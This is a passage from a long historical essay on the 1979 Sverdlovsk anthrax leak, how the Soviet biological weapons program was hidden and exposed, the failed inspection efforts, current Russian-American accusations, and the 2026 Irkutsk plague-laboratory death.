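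A sample of the anthrax Compound 19 was using in 1979 would allow a direct comparison. Meselson included such a sample in his list of questions in November 1992. As of 2001, the Russian military had never provided details of the incident, according to CBS News' *USSR Anthrax Outbreak Still A Mystery*.

### What remains unexplained

The absence of children among the victims is the oddest feature of the outbreak, since the plume crossed a neighborhood with schools. Meselson and colleagues suggested that few young people may have been in its path, or that older people are more susceptible. They supported the second explanation by noting that young people were also scarce among the victims of inhalation anthrax in Russian villages early in the twentieth century.

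Later evidence has not settled whether age affects the risk of anthrax. Kaufmann and Dannenberg (2002), in *Age as a Risk Factor for Cutaneous Human Anthrax*, used records from a district of Haiti where doctors diagnosed 387 cases in 1973. These were skin infections, which may be a poor guide to anthrax of the lungs. They also cite a seven-month-old baby who caught skin anthrax in New York in 2001, so infants are not immune.

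The Soviet physicians explained this by saying that families saved their meat for the person who did the heaviest work, but that explanation fits the list of victims badly. If it were right, pensioners should have been nearly as safe as children, yet the 1994 table lists eight pensioners among the dead, five of them women aged 65 or over.

The skin cases are also puzzling. The Soviet physicians reported 17, but Abramova and Grinberg told Meselson they did not know whether there had really been so many. None turned up at autopsy, which proves little because all 17 patients supposedly survived. Contact with infected animals or with settled spores could account for such cases.

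Romanenko, the city epidemiologist, told CBS News that thousands of samples taken in the area since 1979 had shown no trace of the bacteria. This may not be surprising if less than a gram of spores settled over many square kilometers before the cleanup. He also said the victims had been outdoors at night or in the early morning, or in factories whose ventilation drew in outside air. But a leak that began at night would have had to last for hours to reach the reservists, whose classes started at half past eight.

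The map does not rule out sabotage, because someone releasing spores beside the compound could have produced the same strip of victims. According to the NZ Herald, a theory has gained ground in Russia that Western agents released the spores to undermine the Soviet state. There is no positive evidence of sabotage, and Yeltsin, who as president could question the security services, blamed the Russian military.

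The scientists could identify the place and day of the release, but not what work the staff of Compound 19 were doing. Airborne spores could have escaped from permitted vaccine research or from prohibited weapons production. An American official told The Moscow Times in 1994 that the question of a formal treaty violation was still open.

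## How did the program stay hidden, and how was it exposed?

The American and British governments collected clues for a decade but badly underestimated the program's size. They learned of the wider program from the director of one of its institutes, about five years before Meselson and colleagues published their map of the victims in 1994.

### What Western intelligence knew before 1989

The CIA was cautious at first. In October 1979 it had a Soviet émigré's account of deaths linked to a weapons institute in Sverdlovsk, but its analysts treated an accident there as only one possible explanation, according to summaries by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified American records. The analysts thought it would be surprising for Soviet scientists to work with an agent without having an effective vaccine or antidote, and they found too little evidence to accuse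 Moscow of storing weapons illegally.

As more émigré reports came in, analysts went back to satellite photographs and intercepted communications from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by Defense Minister Ustinov. Apparently nobody had seen the significance of this material before the émigré reports. In March 1980 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency wrote that the evidence strongly suggested an illegal store of biological agents in Sverdlovsk, though it could not confirm that the Soviet Union was producing weapons. When Washington raised the matter that month, the Soviet news agency Tass responded with an article called "A Germ of Lying", which accused the Americans of trying to speed up the arms race.

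The American analysts were right about the source of the outbreak but probably wrong about the later deaths. Like Meselson, they thought inhaled spores would kill too quickly to explain deaths that continued for weeks, so they supposed that the cloud had killed the first victims and that the later ones had eaten meat from infected cattle.

The analysts also thought the release was very large. An army paper of October 1981 put it at tens of kilograms, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 public booklet, *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, put it at up to 10 kilograms. The amount mattered because a laboratory only testing vaccines would not have had kilograms of spores to lose. Meselson and colleagues later calculated that less than a gram had escaped. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, said that he and other experts "hooted" at that estimate. If the lower estimate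 is right, the analysts reached the correct conclusion partly by overestimating the release.

From 1984 the US government accused the Soviet Union of running a whole offensive program, not just one illegal site. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, finds the charge repeated throughout the mid-1980s in the government's regular reports on Soviet compliance with arms control agreements. David Kelly, a British government microbiologist who later took part in all the visits to Soviet and Russian sites, wrote in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002* that by then the British and US governments had an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence. They still made no joint protest.

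American diplomats kept asking about Sverdlovsk. A 1989 State Department cable in the Meselson Archive describes a Soviet reply from August 1988, which Moscow corrected that December. Soviet officials had also asked for more complete information on every laboratory with a Pentagon contract for defense against germs or toxins. The State Department was preparing further questions in 1989, before any senior scientist had defected.

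### Why the warnings did not settle the matter

A satellite picture of a dual-use laboratory does not show what the laboratory is for. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), point out that a large military program should be easier to spot, because it needs special munitions, dedicated units, training exercises and written doctrine. But the Soviet Union hid much of its research and wartime production capacity in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organization, and outsiders have found very little evidence of a doctrine.

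Cross and Carus count about two dozen national biological weapons programs since 1900, most of which had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Given that history, even an analyst who was sure the Soviet Union was cheating would have had little reason to suspect that its program employed tens of thousands of people.

The human sources were weak too. Most of the émigrés were repeating what they had heard from doctors. Meselson told the CIA that none of the evidence pointed to intestinal anthrax, which made him doubt the sources' reliability. If the later victims had eaten bad meat, as the Americans' own theory held, there should have been some intestinal cases. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. Other scientists thought that spores might have escaped from permitted defensive research.

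Washington damaged its own case with the "yellow rain" affair. In a February 1982 estimate, the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had developed fungal toxins and supplied them to Lao and Vietnamese forces, who had used them to kill thousands of people. Later investigations, some involving Meselson, failed to substantiate the charge. But American officials had tied it to the accusation about the Soviet biological weapons program, making both charges together in the 1984 compliance report and in the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 booklet. People who stopped believing in yellow rain therefore had a reason to doubt the accusation about the program, which came from the same agencies but was true. The National Security Archive thinks the affair probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk.

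Western governments may also have worried too little about germ weapons to press the point. Kissinger told Nixon in 1971 that the weapons were of doubtful use, and Cross and Carus argue that most governments have shared this view. An official who agreed would have had little reason to risk nuclear arms talks over a suspected germ laboratory. This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to show how much the view influenced any particular decision.

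Cross and Carus write that American intelligence "grossly underestimated" the program. They add that a former director of the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the US government, called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. The government had said publicly since 1984 that a program existed, so the failure was mainly in judging its size.

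### Pasechnik's defection

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain while on a business trip to France. He described a network of supposedly civilian institutes that was developing genetically engineered pathogens. The British shared his account with the Americans. Kelly considered it the first intelligence credible enough to get the attention of senior policymakers in both countries.

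President George H. W. Bush did not raise the subject when he met Gorbachev at Malta in early December. In Moscow, officials realized how much Pasechnik could reveal and began arguing about what to say. Hoffman describes the dispute using Central Committee papers he obtained. A memorandum of 19 December recorded a decision to keep blaming the Sverdlovsk outbreak on natural causes, although its drafters hinted at a link with the military compound.

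On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that went slightly further, proposing to tell the West that the accident was under investigation and to exchange some information with the United States. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected five days later. He insisted that there had been no accident and argued that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew what he called "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, still complained that Karpov had "no right to disclose" such information.

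Yazov's argument helps explain why the cover-up lasted so long. Each denial made it harder to admit the truth later, because an admission would expose the earlier lies as well as the weapons. The Foreign Ministry had proposed only a small step toward openness, and officials defeated it within a week.

### The confrontation with Gorbachev

Historians disagree about when the first joint protest took place. Leitenberg dates it to mid-March 1990. Hoffman dates it to 14 May, when the British and American ambassadors told Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister, that they had information about a large, secret biological weapons program. Hoffman's date has better support, because Bessmertnykh's notes of the meeting survive and a letter to Gorbachev on the subject is dated the next day. Britain and the United States may also have made a less formal approach in March.

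Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who oversaw the arms industry, wrote the letter at Gorbachev's request. It gave a very selective history of the program. Two days later the US Secretary of State, James Baker, and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went by car to see the monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also had one of the army's biological institutes. On the way, with only two interpreters present, Baker gave Shevardnadze a paper outlining what the Americans knew. Baker recalled that Shevardnadze said "he didn't think it could be so" but promised to check. Bush raised the matter privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and Baker delivered a second paper in July.

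At the end of July, officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft Shevardnadze's answer. An English translation of his talking points, *Biological weapons*, includes the sentence "We have no biological weapons." He was also to say that the Soviet Union was doing nothing that breached the treaty, offer visits to any biological facility named in the American paper, and invite American scientists to work there.

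The statement about weapons may have been worded to be narrowly defensible. According to Leitenberg, Politburo papers from November 1986 onward discuss destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the program, and the destruction apparently began only in late 1989. If the destruction was far enough along by August 1990, Soviet officials could have told themselves that they had no finished weapons. But the research and the mobilization plants still violated the treaty, so the broader assurance was false. In his memoirs, Shevardnadze wrote that Baker might have doubted his honesty over "an unpleasant story", and added that "lying is always unproductive".

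Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when Bush, British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher or other senior officials pressed Gorbachev and Shevardnadze to close the program, all without success. Gorbachev was dealing with German reunification, the end of the Warsaw Pact, food shortages and independence movements, and by then he was relying on hard-liners for support, so a fight with the army over biological weapons would have been risky.

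Western governments also held back, protesting in private because they wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on other matters. Kelly writes that the turmoil in the Soviet Union also limited how hard they could push. Public exposure could have been their strongest threat, but it might have weakened Gorbachev, whom they wanted to keep in office. The British press first named Pasechnik in January 1993, in The Spectator (1993).

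On 22 August 1990, three weeks after Shevardnadze's denial, the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* reported that an accident at a secret military facility had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. It called for a legislative inquiry and said the army was still trying to cover up the accident. The CIA thought that Yeltsin's long association with the city might force a new official explanation, but that recent efforts to clean up the site could prevent a thorough investigation.

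### The visits of 1991

Gorbachev agreed to let American and British experts see some of Biopreparat's sites. In his chapter for VERTIC, Kelly describes long negotiations over the length of the visits, the boundaries of each site, vaccinations and recording. The negotiations gave Soviet officials time to clean the buildings and prepare cover stories.

In January 1991 the visitors went to four institutes that Pasechnik had known well. At Obolensk their hosts kept them out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers, supposedly because of quarantine rules. They learned most at Koltsovo, where technical staff admitted to researching smallpox before senior officials contradicted them. At Pasechnik's former institute in Leningrad, officials said that test chambers built for weapons research were for agricultural projects. The visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived.

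The Soviet side demanded visits in return, and in December 1991 a delegation toured four American sites. Three had been part of the old American offensive program, and the visitors saw derelict production equipment, storage bunkers and lines for filling weapons. They claimed that the United States was keeping a mothballed capability. Kelly considered the claim an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. But old equipment can look like standby capacity to someone who already suspects it.

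Alibek was on the Soviet side for both rounds. He later confirmed to the Americans that he and his colleagues had deceived the visitors.

### Yeltsin's admission

The Soviet Union dissolved that December. According to the National Security Archive, Yeltsin told Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were correct and that an accident at a weapons installation had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In April he signed a decree committing Russia to the treaty. That spring he told a newspaper, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush." He said that some of his experts had done everything they could to hide the truth from him, and that he had caught them "red-handed" at two test sites.

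Leitenberg gives Yeltsin less credit, writing that the United States forced the admission and that the program had continued until March 1992. Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officials who had run it but left them in place, including those who had advised him in January to continue the program. The military never accepted his account. In 1998 General Yevstigneyev, who had worked at Compound 19 in the 1980s, conceded that its workshop had once made copies of American bombs for tests on the Aral Sea island, but said the purpose was to learn how to detect an attack. He also said he had compared three explanations of the 1979 outbreak on a computer, and that sabotage had scored highest.

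New information from defectors soon undermined confidence in Yeltsin's promises. On 22 August 1992 the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and a senior American diplomat, Lawrence Eagleburger, protested about work at the institute Pasechnik had directed. Alibek left for the United States that fall. He knew about more of Biopreparat than Pasechnik, who had run only one institute.

### The Trilateral process

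On 14 September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia issued a joint statement intended to settle the matter. Russia said it had ended its offensive research and dismantled its production lines. It agreed to let the others visit any non-military biological site at any time, provided that commercial secrets were protected. Leitenberg says the statement also committed Russia to opening its military laboratories, but Kelly's summary of the text mentions unrestricted visits only to non-military sites. The three governments spent much of the next few years arguing about procedures for visiting the military ones.

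In November 1992, a Russian commission investigated Pasechnik's former institute while American and British officials observed. According to Kelly's account for VERTIC, the observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The commission found nothing wrong with the institute's current work.

In October 1993 and January 1994, Western teams visited four sites, including the plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk. The agreement limited each round to four sites, and the Russians counted other suspect organizations on the grounds at Berdsk and Omutninsk as separate sites. They would open them only if the visitors gave up another site on their list. Still, the teams found signs of weapons work since 1975 at three of the sites, including large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons. Kelly concluded that the visits had confirmed Western intelligence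 but had not produced a "smoking gun".

Russia again insisted on equal treatment. In early 1994 its inspectors visited two plants belonging to the American drug company Pfizer, a government animal disease laboratory and a British vaccine company. Pfizer, worried about its commercial secrets, let the inspectors in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened personally. The British company handled its visit comfortably with help from government advisers. Kelly thinks the American industry's anger contributed to the US government's decision in 2001 to reject a proposed verification agreement for the whole treaty.

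At a meeting in London in April 1994, the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their own past weapons programs. The Russians offered nothing in return, and their presentation in Moscow that October fell well short of what the others expected. New rules limited visits to two days and required all sides to agree on the objectives in advance. The diplomats met once more, in October 1995, and made almost no progress.

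Russia obstructed the talks, and the United States and Britain let them lapse. Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators for the failure, and their refusal to open the military sites or give a full account of the program is good evidence for this. But Kelly adds that the last step was an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to his American counterpart, Warren Christopher, who never answered it. By then Washington had other business with Moscow that looked more likely to succeed.

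### Which evidence exposed the program?

Pasechnik and Alibek did more to expose the program than any inspection team. Western governments used Pasechnik's information to decide which sites to visit and to judge what their hosts told them. Russia never supplied a full account that inspectors could check buildings against, so they had to rely on defectors and satellite pictures. Kelly compares this with Iraq, where the United Nations had far more intrusive inspection powers in the 1990s. By his account, Iraq also denied its biological program until an important defector described it.

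Insiders are still an unreliable means of exposing a secret weapons program. Biopreparat had existed for fifteen years before the director of one of its institutes defected. Both of the main defectors came from Biopreparat, which Kelly places at the edge of the program. The military laboratories at the program's center remained closed after the talks ended.

The Sverdlovsk accident warned outsiders earlier, but it drew attention to a single military compound and revealed almost nothing about the civilian institutes. It also kept the subject under discussion through the 1980s and gave Soviet journalists a question they could investigate without secret files. The Central Committee papers became available too late to help Western negotiators. They are most useful to historians, who can compare what Soviet officials told foreigners with what they told one another.

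The inspections still confirmed what Pasechnik had said about the places the teams saw, which made his account of other places more credible. The process led to the destruction of some equipment at Obolensk. Berdsk and Omutninsk changed to other work, though Kelly is unsure how much the visits contributed. He also believes the process encouraged Yeltsin's admission, but Yeltsin spoke before the Trilateral Statement, so only the earlier visits and protests could have influenced him.

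The visits were a poor test of what inspectors can do. Long negotiations gave Soviet officials time to prepare for the January 1991 visits. Under the 1992 agreement the hosts had a few days' notice at most, but Kelly thought the Russian sites had clearly been prepared. In both rounds the hosts limited what the teams could see and never let them into the army's laboratories. Teams with a right to enter any building, including the army's, might have found much more. But without Pasechnik's information, they would have had to choose among hundreds of ordinary-looking laboratories and drug factories.

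### Were the leaders deceived too?

Leitenberg writes that the Politburo papers prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew about an illegal program while he was denying it to Bush, Thatcher and Baker. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role before May 1990 unclear and says only that Zaikov's letter gave Gorbachev some of the details. Since the Politburo was discussing the stockpiles by 1986, it is hard to believe that Gorbachev, as general secretary, knew nothing until 1990. Britain and the United States kept raising the issue for more than a year after he received Zaikov's letter, so ignorance cannot excuse his later denials.

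Gorbachev may still have known much less than Pasechnik. Leitenberg says that military officials habitually lied to him and to the Politburo, and Hoffman reads Zaikov's letter as evidence that Soviet officials lied to one another and to their president. Gorbachev could therefore have known that the country was breaking the treaty without knowing how many institutes were involved or what they had made. He also had little reason to investigate, since learning more would have made it harder to repeat his assurances to Bush.

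Shevardnadze's surprise in Baker's car is less convincing. Four months earlier, his ministry had proposed more openness about Sverdlovsk, and Yazov had rejected the idea. He may not have known the scale of the program in May, but by August he had helped prepare the reply he gave Baker, and the remark in his memoirs suggests he knew the reply was untrue.

Yeltsin has the best claim to have been deceived, although most of the evidence comes from him. He said he learned only later that the army had moved the Sverdlovsk work to another region instead of ending it, and the transfer to Stepnogorsk supports that part of his story. But by 1992 he knew that the program's managers had lied to him, and he still left them in charge of closing it. In January 1993, nine months after he ordered the work to stop, The Spectator reported signs that they were disobeying him.

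## Did the program end, and can anyone check today?

Most of the civilian half of the Soviet program ended in the 1990s, and foreign visitors saw enough of it to be fairly confident of that. Nobody outside Russia can be as confident about the military half, because the army's three biological institutes, in Kirov, Yekaterinburg and Sergiev Posad (the Soviet-era Zagorsk), have never admitted foreign inspectors. In April 2025 the US government said that Russia still had an offensive program. Russia denies it, and the Biological Weapons Convention gives nobody the right to inspect.

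### The sites that opened

Foreign grants gave outsiders more access to the former weapons laboratories than the Trilateral process did. From 1994 the United States, the European Union and Japan paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, mainly through a science center in Moscow, to keep them from selling their skills abroad. The grants brought foreign researchers into Biopreparat's old institutes at Koltsovo and Obolensk, and into the Agriculture Ministry's laboratories. World Health Organization (WHO) safety teams have also inspected Koltsovo, because it is one of two places where the WHO lets scientists keep the smallpox virus.

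The most thorough dismantling took place outside Russia. The Stepnogorsk plant, which had taken over anthrax production from Compound 19, was in Kazakhstan, which became independent when the Soviet Union collapsed. Kazakhstan let American officials into the plant in 1995 and later accepted American money to tear down its production lines. In 2002 an American team working with Uzbekistan destroyed anthrax that the Soviet army had buried on Vozrozhdeniye Island. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan had inherited the sites without the generals who ran them, so they had little reason to keep the program secret.

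In Russia, a grant gave visitors the right to enter the laboratory they were funding, but not neighboring buildings. That access shrank after Russia let its main threat-reduction agreement with the United States expire in 2013 and left the science center in 2015. Much of what outsiders know about the converted sites is therefore more than ten years old. They know far less about the three military institutes, including Compound 19.

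### The American finding of April 2025

Each year the US government reports to Congress on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024, concludes that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and is violating the treaty. The department says Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program and has developed it further. It also says Russia can produce biological agents and deploy them for a range of military purposes.

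The U.S. State Department uses "violation" only for cases it considers settled and "concerns" where the facts or the law remain uncertain. It found violations by Russia and North Korea but raised only concerns about China and Iran.

The finding is much stronger than the public evidence for it, most of which concerns secrecy. Treaty members have exchanged information about their biological work every year since 1987, under a political commitment that nobody enforces. Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research. According to the department, Russia has never disclosed its military sites or the testing there in these reports, has never fully acknowledged the Soviet program, and has made disclosing information about that program a crime.

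The other main evidence is construction at the institute in Sergiev Posad, where Soviet scientists once developed viruses into weapons. The department describes renovations there costing millions of dollars. In October 2024 The Washington Post published satellite images of about ten new buildings at the site, some with features typical of laboratories for the most dangerous pathogens. As at Sverdlovsk in 1980, satellite images cannot show whether the people inside are developing vaccines or weapons.

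American sanctions may be a third kind of evidence. In 2024 the US government sanctioned three organizations and two individuals for procuring items for Russian military institutes. It did not name the items, and it linked the institutes to chemical as well as biological weapons, so an outsider cannot tell what the purchases were for.

The department defines a biological warfare program as an effort, approved by a country's leaders, to obtain agents for possible use as weapons. By that definition, the most important evidence would be an order, a plan, a weapon or a stockpile, but the public text describes none of these. Secret annexes may contain such evidence, but readers without a security clearance can't check them.

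U.S. agencies were right about the Soviet program in the 1980s but probably wrong about yellow rain, so their record lends only limited support to the current finding. That finding is also old. The Arms Control Association (2005) reported that the State Department was already accusing Moscow of keeping an offensive program, citing Russia's refusal to provide information and the influential jobs still held by former Soviet weapons officials. Some of the 2025 text seems to come from an earlier edition, since it describes Yeltsin's April 1992 decree as "nearly 30 years" old.

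The strongest part of the American case is that Russia never accounted for what it inherited. Russia promised in 1992 to end the program, but nobody has shown that the military institutes destroyed their cultures, equipment or plans. If the program has ended, Russia could clear up much of the doubt by letting visitors into the institutes. Its refusal is weak evidence of current weapons work, though, because an army may also want to hide past crimes or legal defensive research. Russia probably kept much of the army's Soviet-era knowledge and many of its facilities, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it is using them to make weapons.

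### Russia's accusations against others

Russia denies having an offensive program and accuses the United States and Ukraine of breaking the treaty. In 2022 it claimed that they were running military biological laboratories in Ukraine and took the matter to the UN Security Council. The Wikipedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* describes this as the only time the treaty's complaint procedure has been used and calls the accusation a debunked conspiracy theory. In November 2022 only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

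The first complaint under the treaty came from Russia, the successor to the Soviet Union, which had violated the treaty on a larger scale than any other state. Russia's proposal for an investigation fell far short of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without the vetoes.

Russia renewed the charge in June 2026. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, commander of Russia's chemical and biological defense troops, cited material that Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, had declassified that month. Gabbard had announced an investigation into American funding of 120 laboratories abroad, more than 40 of them in Ukraine. Rtishchev pointed to a map of Ukrainian laboratories whose studies involved the pathogens that cause plague, anthrax, Ebola and other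 diseases. The Defense Ministry said the documents also indicated that American officials had concealed information about the laboratories.

Even if Rtishchev described the documents accurately, they would not establish a violation. Public health laboratories may lawfully keep dangerous pathogens, which they need to diagnose outbreaks. Russia's own anti-plague institutes keep plague bacteria for the same reason. Concealing who paid for a laboratory would be legitimate grounds for a political complaint, but it would not be evidence that the staff were making weapons.

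The same standard should apply to the American case against Russia, which also rests largely on secrecy and dual-use buildings. The American case is still stronger, because Russia inherited a proven offensive program and has kept its core facilities closed to outsiders, while Russia's accusation against Ukraine has no comparable history to support it.

### Why the treaty still has no inspectors

In 1995 members of the treaty began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement to create an inspection system. By spring 2001 they had a full draft. It would have required governments to declare their main defensive laboratories and certain other sites, accept visits to them, and allow investigations when another member suspected a violation.

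The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch a determined cheat and would put the secrets of drug companies and defense laboratories at risk. That December they tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

The visits to Biopreparat had shown that the objection about cheating was partly sound, but it was a weaker argument against inspecting large, well-known sites. Visits under the protocol might have revealed little at Kirov or Sergiev Posad, but the protocol would have given other governments a legal way to ask for entry, and a refusal would have been a breach.

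Members did not formally take up verification again for more than twenty years, until a 2022 conference set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists the group's seven topics, which include compliance and verification, transparency, new science, and international cooperation and assistance. This broad agenda makes agreement harder because members decide by consensus. A government that cares mostly about aid can hold up verification until it gets what it wants, and a government that dislikes inspections can hold it up for any reason. Russia and the United States both take part while accusing each other of violating the treaty.

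The group met for two weeks in August 2025, and the treaty's members held their annual meeting that December. At the time of the December meeting, the treaty had no inspectors and no agreed way to verify compliance. According to the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the members had planned annual meetings only for 2023 to 2026. The next full review conference is due by 2027.

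Some Russians also favor verification in principle. In the Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, a lecturer at a Moscow veterinary academy urges Russia to support stronger institutions for the treaty, including verification. The lecturer, who does not speak for the government, also complains about secretive military activity by the United States and NATO. Each side can want inspections of the other, so the test is whether Russia would open its three institutes in return.

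### Could AI do the checking?

In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, welcomed this as a significant milestone. But a December 2025 article from INSS, the institute at the US National Defense University that also published their commentary, warned that the same technology could help governments hide violations or get around the checks.

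An AI system could compare scientific papers, equipment purchases, satellite images, disease reports and the members' annual declarations, and pick out inconsistencies that human analysts would miss. Because it would not have to enter a building, it might avoid the worry about trade secrets that helped defeat the 2001 protocol, but it also could not reveal what was happening inside a closed military laboratory. Biopreparat's factories did make medicines, so their purchase and product records would have looked mostly genuine.

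False alarms would also be a problem. Suppose that 10,000 laboratories and plants were worth watching and ten were doing banned work. A system that caught all ten but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would produce about 110 suspects, about 100 of them innocent. Inspectors could visit all 110 and identify the ten. Without inspectors, governments would argue over the list, and each would be tempted to believe only the alarms about its rivals.

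The members would also have to agree on who built the system and what data it used. Russia would be unlikely to trust an American system that flagged Sergiev Posad, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Russian one. AI could help inspectors decide much better where to look, but it is a poor substitute for inspections.

### The death in Irkutsk

In 2026 a death in Siberia tested how much outsiders could learn about an incident at a Russian laboratory. Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old employee of the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Research Institute, died on 2 October, a few days after entering the hospital with severe pneumonia. The institute belongs to the public health network that played a minor part in the Soviet weapons program, and its normal, legal work includes plague research.

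Russia confirmed Shipilova's death to WHO, and the authorities isolated or monitored about 200 contacts. Young (2026), in *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague*, found that a D. N. Shipilova from the institute had co-written a study involving plague bacteria earlier that year.

The cause of Shipilova's death is disputed. News outlets soon reported that she had caught pneumonic plague, which infects the lungs and can spread from person to person. According to Meduza's *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia* (2026), pro-government outlets almost immediately deleted their stories. Kanchwala (2026), in *Who Is Darya Shipilova?*, reported that the governor of neighboring Buryatia had called it plague, while the federal health agency described pneumonia of unknown cause. Gefen (2026), in *Mystery in Siberia*, relayed a story, which no official has confirmed, that a test tube had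 broken in the laboratory, and wrote that the authorities had opened a criminal investigation into safety failures.

WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026), a public notice about the case, gives Russia's account. Russian officials told WHO that the region had registered no recent plague cases and that the laboratory had had no biosecurity incident. They said that Shipilova and all the contacts had tested negative for the dangerous pathogens on their list, and that no contact had fallen ill. WHO saw no evidence that an infection was spreading, but called the lack of a confirmed diagnosis a key uncertainty.

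Reports of a second case are also inconsistent. *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia* (Patnaik, 2026) reports two deaths and a second employee with pneumonia. WHO's notice records one death, and Russia said there had been no further case of severe pneumonia linked to it. The second death is best treated as an error or a rumor unless better evidence appears.

On 7 October Maria Van Kerkhove, a senior WHO official, said the agency did not know how Shipilova had died and asked Russia for more information, according to AsiaOne's *UN health agency wants more details from Russia* (2026). The US State Department sent its own request. The next day the regional governor, Igor Kobzev, announced that the health checks were over. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says Checks Following Siberian Plague Lab Death Are Complete* (2026) reported that officials had found no dangerous pathogens in nearly 5,000 samples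 but still had not said definitively whether plague could have killed her.

Kobzev called the illness community-acquired pneumonia, Meduza reported in *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026). The term means pneumonia caught outside a hospital. It does not identify the microbe, so it neither confirms nor rules out an infection at work.

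The healthy contacts are some evidence against plague, since the pneumonic form can spread through coughing. But many patients infect nobody, especially if doctors isolate them and give their contacts antibiotics. The quarantine is equally ambiguous, because doctors would sensibly take precautions when an employee of a plague institute developed severe pneumonia, even if they later found another cause. If she did have plague, she could have caught it outside the laboratory. The Straits Times' *Dozens quarantined in Siberia after plague institute lab worker dies* (2026) notes that small wild mammals in Siberia carry the bacterium.

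News of the Sverdlovsk leak took about nine months to appear in the émigré press. WHO learned of the death in Irkutsk from media reports on the day it happened, and got an answer from the Russian government. But all the test results came from Russian officials, and WHO cannot send its own investigators without Russia's permission. By mid-October Russia had published no diagnosis. An independent laboratory could probably establish one if Russia shared preserved tissue or the full test records.

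## Was accident a greater danger than deliberate use?

The Soviet Union worked on biological weapons for more than sixty years, and the only mass deaths that researchers have firmly traced to the program came from an accident in a Soviet city. This is the basis for the claim that the main danger from a restrained but secretive state is the weapons it builds in secret and the pathogens that escape.

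The claim that accident was the greater danger is strongest as an argument about causes. A leader considering an attack has to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation and of an epidemic that may spread back across the border, but these risks do not prevent accidents, which happen without anyone ordering them. In Alibek's account of Sverdlovsk, a supervisor failed to copy a note into a logbook, and fear of American missiles would not have made him more careful. Staff at a weapons plant also have to avoid mistakes on every shift, while leaders can decide against an attack once and not reconsider for years.

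Even if all of this is true, attacks could still be the greater danger, because one attack might kill far more people than one leak. The comparison depends on how often each happens and how many people it kills.

### Who has used biological weapons?

Almost all the known victims of biological warfare were Chinese, mostly civilians, killed in Japanese attacks, according to Carus (2017) in *A Short History of Biological Warfare*. In the port of Ningbo, where Japanese forces started an outbreak of plague in October 1940, one count lists 1,554 dead, more than twenty times the toll at Sverdlovsk. Estimates of the deaths from all of Japan's attacks run to about 200,000, although nobody has a reliable figure.

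No other state is known to have used biological weapons on that scale. Germany ran a sabotage campaign with germs in the First World War, and Carus judges that the known uses since 1945 were no more advanced. Cross and Carus mention Rhodesian and South African use against guerrillas, and assassinations with toxins. They add that such covert use has usually gone undetected, so the list is probably incomplete.

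The Soviet Union has a better record than Japan on the use of biological weapons, but not a clean one. Alibek claimed that the Red Army spread tularemia near Stalingrad, which would have been large-scale use, but his claim is disputed. *On the Brink of Bacteriological War*, a history of the period, finds better evidence that Soviet-backed partisans occasionally used biological agents against the German occupiers. Carus (2015), reviewing the literature in *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, found that some other reported attacks never happened or rest on poor evidence.

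Worldwide, deliberate use has killed far more people than the known accidents in weapons programs. The claim that restrained states do more harm by accident avoids this objection only by leaving Japan out. A state counts as restrained because it has not attacked anyone, so the claim is almost true by definition. It would be more useful if other governments could recognize a restrained state in advance. Seven states had biological weapons programs between the world wars, by Cross and Carus's count, and it would have been hard to predict which of them would use the weapons on a large scale.

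### The smallpox outbreak in Aralsk

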